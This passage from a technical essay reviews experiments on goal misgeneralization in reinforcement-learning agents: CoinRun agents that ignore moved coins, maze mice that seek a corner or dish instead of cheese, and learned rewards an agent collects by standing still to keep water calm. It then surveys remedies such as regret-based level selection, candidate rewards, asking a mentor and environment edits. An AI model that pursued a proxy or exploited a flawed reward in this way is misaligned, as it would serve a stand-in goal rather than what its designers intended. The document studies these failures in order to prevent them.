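An agent trained this way earned 0.98 in Lift with the colors swapped. With noise of 0.1 it earned only 0.44, about the same as the ordinary agent. The method removed the problem with color but not the general sensitivity to noise, so the two must be at least partly separate. This supports the view that the ordinary agent had learned something specific about color and position, but it doesn't establish that the arm reached for the side of the table that the color indicated.

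The same question arises for Stack, where RSC-SAC raised the reward from 0.26 to 0.77. The ordinary agent may have carried the cube to where the plate would have been in training, a location proxy that depends on where the cube started. Or it may have found the plate but failed to place the cube properly. Recording where the arm released the cube would show which happened.

### When the reward has a usual position

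A reward's position can be as consistent as the floor or color that appears with it. Déletang and colleagues trained two agents to collect a reward in a square room. The reward could appear anywhere in the room for one agent, but only in the southern quadrant for the other. Both agents started each episode at a random spot. The experimenters then placed the reward in each of the four quadrants.

| Reward's position | Trained on the whole room | Trained on the south only |
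|---|---|---|
| South | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| West | 98.8% | 71.1% |
| East | 98.7% | 50.7% |
| North | 98.5% | 23.0% |

The second agent's success fell as the reward moved away from its usual position in the south, much as the maze-solving mouse found the cheese less often when the cheese was far from the corner. The agent also did better in the west than in the east, which distance can't explain because both are equally far from the south. That difference may be specific to the one agent tested.

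Several explanations fit these success rates. The agent may always have headed south and sometimes crossed a reward on the way, particularly if it started in the north. It may have been drawn to both the reward and the south, in which case it would have collected more rewards. Or it may have failed to detect the reward properly in unfamiliar places and wandered about. The experimenters recorded only whether the agent collected the reward. Running it with no reward in the room would help to distinguish these explanations, because an agent that used location as a proxy for the reward should still go south, and its path would show how many rewards it would have collected by accident.

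### When the companion really is the goal

In the tasks so far, the reward itself was always correct. But when a network learns the reward from examples, the learned reward can also depend on an accompanying feature. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* tests this with six small gridworld tasks. A network first learns a reward function from comparisons that indicate which of two recorded episodes is better. An agent then trains with PPO on the learned reward instead of the environment's own.

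In three of these tasks, the agent has to reach a goal square while holding a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stands still. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water indicates that it has arrived, so a reward function that learned to reward calm water would fit these recordings. But an agent trained on this reward can collect it by standing still anywhere.

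The agent discovers by itself that it can have the water without the goal, so no experimenter has to move anything to separate them. An agent that stood still for this reason would be seeking the water itself, which only accompanies the goal. This would not be goal misgeneralization, because the mistake would lie in the learned reward.

The results differed greatly between training runs. In the version of the task with a row of lava to cross, the standard method averaged a return of 8.70 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.83. A method that chose its comparisons more carefully averaged 17.65, with a standard deviation of 1.97. According to the researchers, the results depended mainly on how many of the five runs learned to reward the wrong feature. An average over such runs mixes agents that reached the goal with agents that pursued calm water, so it describes neither group.

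The other three tasks used position and color. In one, the goal square was usually in the same place. In another, the correct door was usually in the upper wall. In the third, the key that the agent had to fetch was usually yellow while other objects were not. Each pattern held with a probability of 90 percent in training and was absent from the test. In the task with the goal square, agents trained with the standard method earned about half as much in the test as those trained with the more careful one (3.51 against 7.21), even though they had trained on some levels that broke the pattern.

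## How often training must separate the object from the reward

A few training levels that break the usual pattern may not correct an agent, as the task with the goal square showed, but in CoinRun they helped considerably. Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, varying how many training levels had the coin in a random place. With random coins in just 2 percent of levels, agents ran past the coin to the end of the level much less often. Adding more random coins helped further.

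Ignoring the coin in those levels would have reduced total reward very little. The standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested got 59 percent of randomly placed coins, mostly by accident. At that rate, an agent that ignored misplaced coins in 2 percent of levels would lose at most 0.8 percent of its total reward. But the loss is concentrated in the levels where the agent misses the coin. There it gets 0 when its critic predicted close to 10, so PPO makes a large correction.

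Shah and colleagues moved the coin a shorter distance but in every level, placing it at random in the last 20 percent. An agent trained this way also collected coins placed anywhere in the level. In mazes, the mouse kept using the corner as a proxy until the cheese was placed across quite a large region during training. One likely reason for the difference is that the CoinRun image scrolls with the character. A coin just ahead of the character looks much the same in the middle of a level as near the end, whereas the cheese appears in a different part of the image when its position in the maze changes.

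Both experiments rewarded the agents for coins away from the wall, which was enough to remove the wall's value in the earlier worked example. Neither measured whether the wall kept some value for these agents. The smallest share above zero that Langosco and colleagues tried was 2 percent, so their results don't show how rare levels with the coin away from the wall can be before they stop working.

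### Which levels count

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests training in which as few as 0.001 percent of levels separate the object from the reward. It calls a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, and *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than *C* short of the best possible intended return.

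The words "at least one" matter because several policies may be equally good for the proxy. If the proxy is to reach a corner and walls completely block that corner, every policy is equally good at reaching it, including one that goes to the cheese and one that never moves. The level still counts as distinguishing, but a mouse that happened to go to the cheese would not be penalized. If walls block the cheese instead, every policy earns zero reward and the mouse can't learn anything from the level, wherever the cheese is.

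The researchers built three games on a grid of 13 by 13 squares, each with a 25 percent chance of being a wall.

| Game | Proxy goal | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed independently | About 1% |
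| Keys and chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The last column gives the share of distinguishing levels at which agents reliably generalized as intended under ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture. The researchers trained the agents with PPO for 200 million steps (400 million for keys and chests), then tested them on both kinds of level.

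With smaller shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, they earned little reward but often reached the corner or the dish, or carried many spare keys. They had therefore kept their skills and were pursuing the proxy.

The dish is the most direct test so far of how an agent treats an object that always accompanies the reward. It moves around the maze with the cheese, so the mouse can't rely on a fixed place or direction. Unlike a key, which opens a chest, the dish never helps the mouse get the reward. The dish shares a square with the cheese, whereas the wall in CoinRun stands next to the coin.

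Keys and chests may need more distinguishing levels because pursuing the proxy reduces the return less in each of them. Suppose a mouse collects all ten keys first and so opens each of its three chests 40 steps late. With a discount factor of 0.999, this reduces its return by only about 4 percent. It loses a whole chest only if it runs out of time after 128 steps.

### Why the dish was easier to correct than the corner

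A mouse that learns to go to the dish already has most of the skills it needs to go to the cheese, because the two appear together in a different place in each ordinary level and the mouse has to learn to reach any square. Training then only has to change which object the mouse goes to. In the corner game, the target is in the same place in every ordinary level, so the rare distinguishing levels must teach the mouse both that the cheese matters and how to reach it in the rest of the maze.

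Tests with the cheese in 122 positions in one maze fit this explanation. With more distinguishing levels in training, mice found the cheese in more of the positions, though some still missed it in certain places. The maps show only one agent for each training setup, so some of these misses may be peculiar to that agent. If the mice had only needed to learn that the cheese was the goal, they would probably have started finding it in almost all the positions at the same time. Some of the failures in the corner game may therefore be failures of capability by Shah and colleagues' definition.

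The games also end differently. The dish game ends when the mouse touches either the cheese or the dish. A mouse that reaches an empty dish goes from an expected reward of nearly 1 to a final reward of 0 in a single step. In the corner game, a mouse that reaches an empty corner can keep waiting there. If its critic still predicts a reward of nearly 1 on the next step, the prediction error on each step is close to zero, and training may take much longer to correct the prediction. An experimenter could test this by making the corner game end when the mouse reaches the corner.

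In another corner experiment, the cheese in distinguishing levels always lay within a square region around the corner. The researchers varied the region from a few squares to the whole maze, and ordinary training produced low returns for every size. With so few distinguishing levels, keeping the cheese near the corner did not help.

The 1 percent figure for the dish also depends on how visible the dish is to the mouse. These agents receive a stack of grids (channels) instead of pixels. Each channel has a 1 where a certain kind of object is and a 0 elsewhere. The cheese has one channel, but the researchers gave the dish six identical ones to encourage the mouse to pursue it. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, if all the channels are equally salient, the dish should end up with six sevenths of the value and the cheese with one seventh.

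When the dish had only one channel, agents were somewhat robust even with very few distinguishing levels. This is expected because nothing in the observations then favors the dish over the cheese. Even agents trained with no distinguishing levels should on average reach the cheese first about as often as the dish. When the dish had more channels, ordinary training was much more likely to produce a dish-seeker.

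The wall in CoinRun may have a similar advantage because of its size. But the network in CoinRun must also learn to detect both objects from pixels, whereas these grids provide each object's exact position. We therefore can't infer from the dish result what share a visual agent would need.

### Share or total number?

In the dish game, agents trained at a share of 0.1 percent still misgeneralized after 200 million steps but gradually stopped as training continued. At lower shares, agents given 1,500 million steps of ordinary training were still less robust than agents trained for 200 million steps with most of the methods described below.

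These results do not show whether the share of distinguishing levels matters or only their total number. If both kinds of level last about equally long, a share of 0.1 percent gives the agent 200,000 steps in distinguishing levels over a normal run of 200 million steps, and 1.5 million over a run of 1,500 million. That 1.5 million is close to the 2 million steps that a share of 1 percent gives in a normal run, which were enough. At 0.01 percent, even the longest run gives only 150,000 steps, fewer than the 200,000 that were not enough at 0.1 percent. The results are therefore roughly what one would expect if only the total number of these steps mattered.

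### How a dish-seeker can pass training

The paper's first theorem shows why rare distinguishing levels may fail to rule out a proxy goal. Training never finds a perfectly optimal policy, so the theorem assumes that training may stop at any policy whose average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best. If the share of distinguishing levels, α, is at most ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy on every level.

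Suppose that 5 in 1,000 training levels separate the cheese from the dish, and that training tolerates a 1 percent loss of reward. If a perfect agent earns 1 in each level, for a total of 1,000, an agent needs 990 to pass. An agent that seeks only the dish earns the full reward in 995 levels, so it passes even if it earns nothing in the other five. If every level after training separates the two objects, the same agent may earn nothing.

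The proof works the same way in general. The proxy-seeking policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If a share β of deployment levels is distinguishing, its average loss in deployment is more than β*C*.

This shows that goal misgeneralization is possible but not that it is likely. The theorem doesn't model inductive biases, and an agent that seeks the cheese also passes training. The theorem also doesn't give the size of ε for a real training method. The researchers consider the effect of longer training consistent with the theorem, since more training should reduce ε.

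Training with enough distinguishing levels to rule out a pure dish-seeker may not rule out an agent that values both objects. Suppose 15 levels in 1,000 separate the objects. A pure dish-seeker earns nothing in them, so it loses 15 and fails, because the allowed loss is only 10. An agent that goes to whichever object is nearer gets the cheese in about half of these levels, so it loses only 7 or 8 and passes. In deployment it would still miss the cheese about half the time.

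### Training on the levels with the most regret

If distinguishing levels are rare, one remedy is to find them and train on them more often. The designer might not know what the proxy is, so the method needs some other way to recognize these levels. The paper uses *regret*, which for a given level is

regret = best possible return − the agent's return

A dish-seeker has almost no regret when the cheese is on the dish and a regret of nearly 1 when it is elsewhere. In the example with 5 distinguishing levels in 1,000, its average regret is at most 0.005. But if an adversary chooses the levels, it will choose only those five, and the agent's average regret will rise to nearly 1.

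Training under *minimax expected regret* searches for the policy with the lowest regret against such an adversary. By the second theorem, any policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in deployment, whatever the mixture of levels. When the agent can see the whole level, one policy can in principle be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε against the worst mixture, and therefore against every other mixture. The dish-seeker's maximum regret is far above an ε of 0.01.

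Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of optimal on every mixture is within ε of the minimax solution.

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose, and it assumes that the reward is correct in them. It also weakens if the agent sees only part of a level, as in CoinRun. Two levels may look the same at first but require different actions, so no policy can be optimal in both. The adversary can keep choosing such levels, where some regret is unavoidable, and training need not reduce the agent's regret on other levels below that amount.

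When the researchers trained the agent on the levels where it earned the least, the adversary filled about 80 percent of its collection with mazes where the mouse could not reach the cheese, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary corner mazes. The mice did poorly even on ordinary levels. Impossible mazes yield no reward, but they also have no regret, because the best possible return is zero.

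### How the adversary finds distinguishing levels

In practice, the adversary is a program that keeps a collection of 4,096 levels. The simpler of the two methods in the paper, *robust prioritized level replay* (PLR), alternates between two kinds of round:

1. It draws new levels from the training mixture, lets the agent play them without learning, estimates the agent's regret and keeps the levels with the highest estimates.
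2. It trains the agent on levels from the collection and updates their estimates.

The second method, *ACCEL*, adds a third kind of round. After the agent trains on some levels, the program makes copies with 12 small random changes, such as an added wall or a new starting square, and estimates the agent's regret on them. In the main experiments, these changes never separated the cheese from the dish or brought them together, so they could produce a distinguishing level only from one that ACCEL had already found.

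Both methods usually played distinguishing levels more often than those levels appeared in the mixture. In the corner game, a 1 percent share of these levels was enough for every version, while ordinary training needed about 10 percent. With exact regret values, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001 percent.

Training for 200 million steps takes about 6,100 rounds of learning, and ACCEL tests new levels about as many times. If each of its 256 parallel games tries one new level each time, ACCEL draws about 1.6 million levels in total, and only about 16 of them are distinguishing. The rest of the agent's distinguishing experience must come from replaying and editing those few levels.

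The researchers also tried a version of ACCEL that could move the cheese and the dish independently. It filled its collection with distinguishing levels even when the training mixture had none. To use it, a designer doesn't need to know that the mouse seeks the dish, but does need to think of letting the two objects move apart. For CoinRun, the designer would need an editor that can move the coin away from the wall.

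Regret-based training took about twice as long as ordinary training in the two cheese games (80 minutes instead of 40 on one graphics processor) because the agent also plays levels it doesn't learn from.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

To get exact regret values, the researchers used a program that calculated the best possible return in each maze. This return is unknown in most tasks, so they also tested an estimate that subtracts the agent's recent average return from the highest return it has ever achieved in that maze.

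This estimate may miss the levels that matter. If a mouse has always gone to the dish in a level and never reached the cheese, its highest return and its recent average are both 0, so the estimated regret is also 0, although the true regret is close to 1. If the mouse reaches the cheese once by accident, the estimate rises sharply. The method still worked fairly well in the two cheese games, presumably because mice that move partly at random sometimes reach the cheese.

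The method failed in keys and chests. Agents are unlikely to achieve a high return by chance in levels with only three chests, so the estimates for these levels were too low. The adversary did not favor distinguishing levels, and ACCEL did worse than both ordinary training and PLR. It probably did worse than PLR because its greater freedom let it make more copies of the wrong levels.

Another common estimate has a similar blind spot. *Positive value loss*, as *TRACED* (2025) defines it for an episode of *T* steps, is

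(1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> max(Σ<sub>*k*≥*t*</sub> (γλ)<sup>*k*−*t*</sup> δ<sub>*k*</sub>, 0)

Here δ<sub>*k*</sub> is positive if step *k* turned out better than the critic predicted and negative if it turned out worse, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. Suppose a mouse walks confidently to an empty dish. Its critic's predictions are consistent until the last step, when δ is about −1. Every inner sum is negative, so the formula replaces each one with 0 and the level gets the lowest possible score.

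*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes this estimate as significantly biased because it depends on the agent's current policy, which may be poor. Using the highest return ever achieved reduces the bias. The thesis also warns of the opposite error, in which the adversary overemphasizes levels where the agent does badly because of randomness.

Better estimates of regret may be possible. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called Maximised Negative Advantage, which identified challenging levels better than existing estimates did. If it gives high scores to levels where the agent does worse than the critic predicted, as its name suggests, a level with an empty dish should score high. But a level that separates the cheese from the dish might not be challenging in any other way, so the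 estimate would need to be tested on proxy goals.

### Several candidate rewards

All of these methods need levels that both separate the object from the reward and give the correct reward. ACE, the algorithm that Armstrong and colleagues used on CoinRun, is meant for cases where a designer has such levels but not the correct reward. It explored mostly by heading right, in 50 levels where the coin had been moved, and recorded images from the first 50 steps of each without receiving any reward. It then used these images to propose two candidate rewards.

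The researchers tested two ways to proceed. In one, a person saw an image typical of each candidate and picked the right one, which provides one bit of information. In the other, a "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two candidates.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random program that moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
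| ACE, with the coin chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The prudent agent got more coins than the standard one without any human help. Its goal is additive by design, since it values both the coin and the end of the level. Because a CoinRun level stops when the agent touches the coin, its best strategy would be to go to the end first and then return for the coin. This longer route gives it more chances to die, which could explain part of its lower score.

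ACE can help only if the correct reward is among its candidates. In CoinRun, the two candidates matched the coin and the right-hand end, but an agent might instead value the wall, or the coin and wall as a pair. The relevant features also have to appear separately in some of the unlabeled levels. If the wall is always at the right-hand end, we can't tell from these levels whether the second candidate matches the wall or the place. That doesn't matter if the person chooses the coin, but it would if the wall were the intended goal. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes it hard to judge how well the method would work elsewhere.

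### Asking for help

Another option is to leave the agent unchanged and let it ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. Trinh and colleagues asked whether this reduces goal misgeneralization and answered "mostly yes". In their tests on 1,000 CoinRun levels, agents that asked for help, even very rarely, got the coin more often than agents without help.

Deciding when to ask for help is difficult. Rules based on the agent's next action mostly triggered requests too late, once the agent had reached the far wall, so Trinh and colleagues also tried a program that learned what ordinary training images look like and asked for help when an image looked unusual. On raw images, it did only slightly better than the earlier rules, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels. It did better on the agent's internal signals, but still only about as well as asking at random, and its requests were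 unrelated to when the misplaced coin appeared.

The helper programs trained directly on levels with moved coins did far better than any of these rules, and even better than the mentor playing alone. But a designer who had such levels could train the agent itself on them.

The mentor was an expert agent that needed training on levels with moved coins. A human mentor would not need that training but would need time to answer. The researchers did not reduce the agent's reward to account for this time, and compared methods at equal rates of asking. The agent did not learn from the answers. Each answer replaced a single action, so the agent would still run past the next coin.

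### Moving the objects to correct a learned reward

When a person teaches a robot what to avoid, the learned reward may depend on the wrong nearby object. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, consider a robot arm that should not pass over a laptop with a cup beside it. A person can correct the robot by pulling its arm away from the laptop, but this also moves the arm away from the cup, so the robot can't tell from the correction which object mattered.

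They propose using a separation test as a teaching method, in which the person moves the laptop instead while the robot repeats the same motion. Only the laptop's position changes, so it must be the reason for the correction.

The researchers trained several models in simulation with both kinds of correction, then checked which parts of the table each model penalized. After corrections to the arm, every model penalized the area around both objects. After corrections that moved the laptop, a model that describes each object by its position relative to the arm penalized roughly the right area around the laptop. In this model, moving the laptop left is equivalent to moving the arm right, except that the distance to the cup stays the same. Two models that had to learn the relations between objects on their own penalized areas that were too wide, and an older method did not connect the penalty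 with the laptop at all.

Ngui and colleagues also taught the robot a preference that depends on a combination, to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. They had to include examples with a closed cup, where the laptop didn't matter. The two models that learned relations on their own had close to zero error with the closed cup, so the design that handled the neighboring cup best was not the best at learning a combination.

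The researchers produced all the corrections themselves and have not studied whether ordinary users would choose to move the right object. The models also received each object's type and position, which an agent that sees only pixels would first have to work out. Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the correct goal. If the laptop and the cup always stood together during training on the corrected reward, the agent could still learn to avoid the cup.
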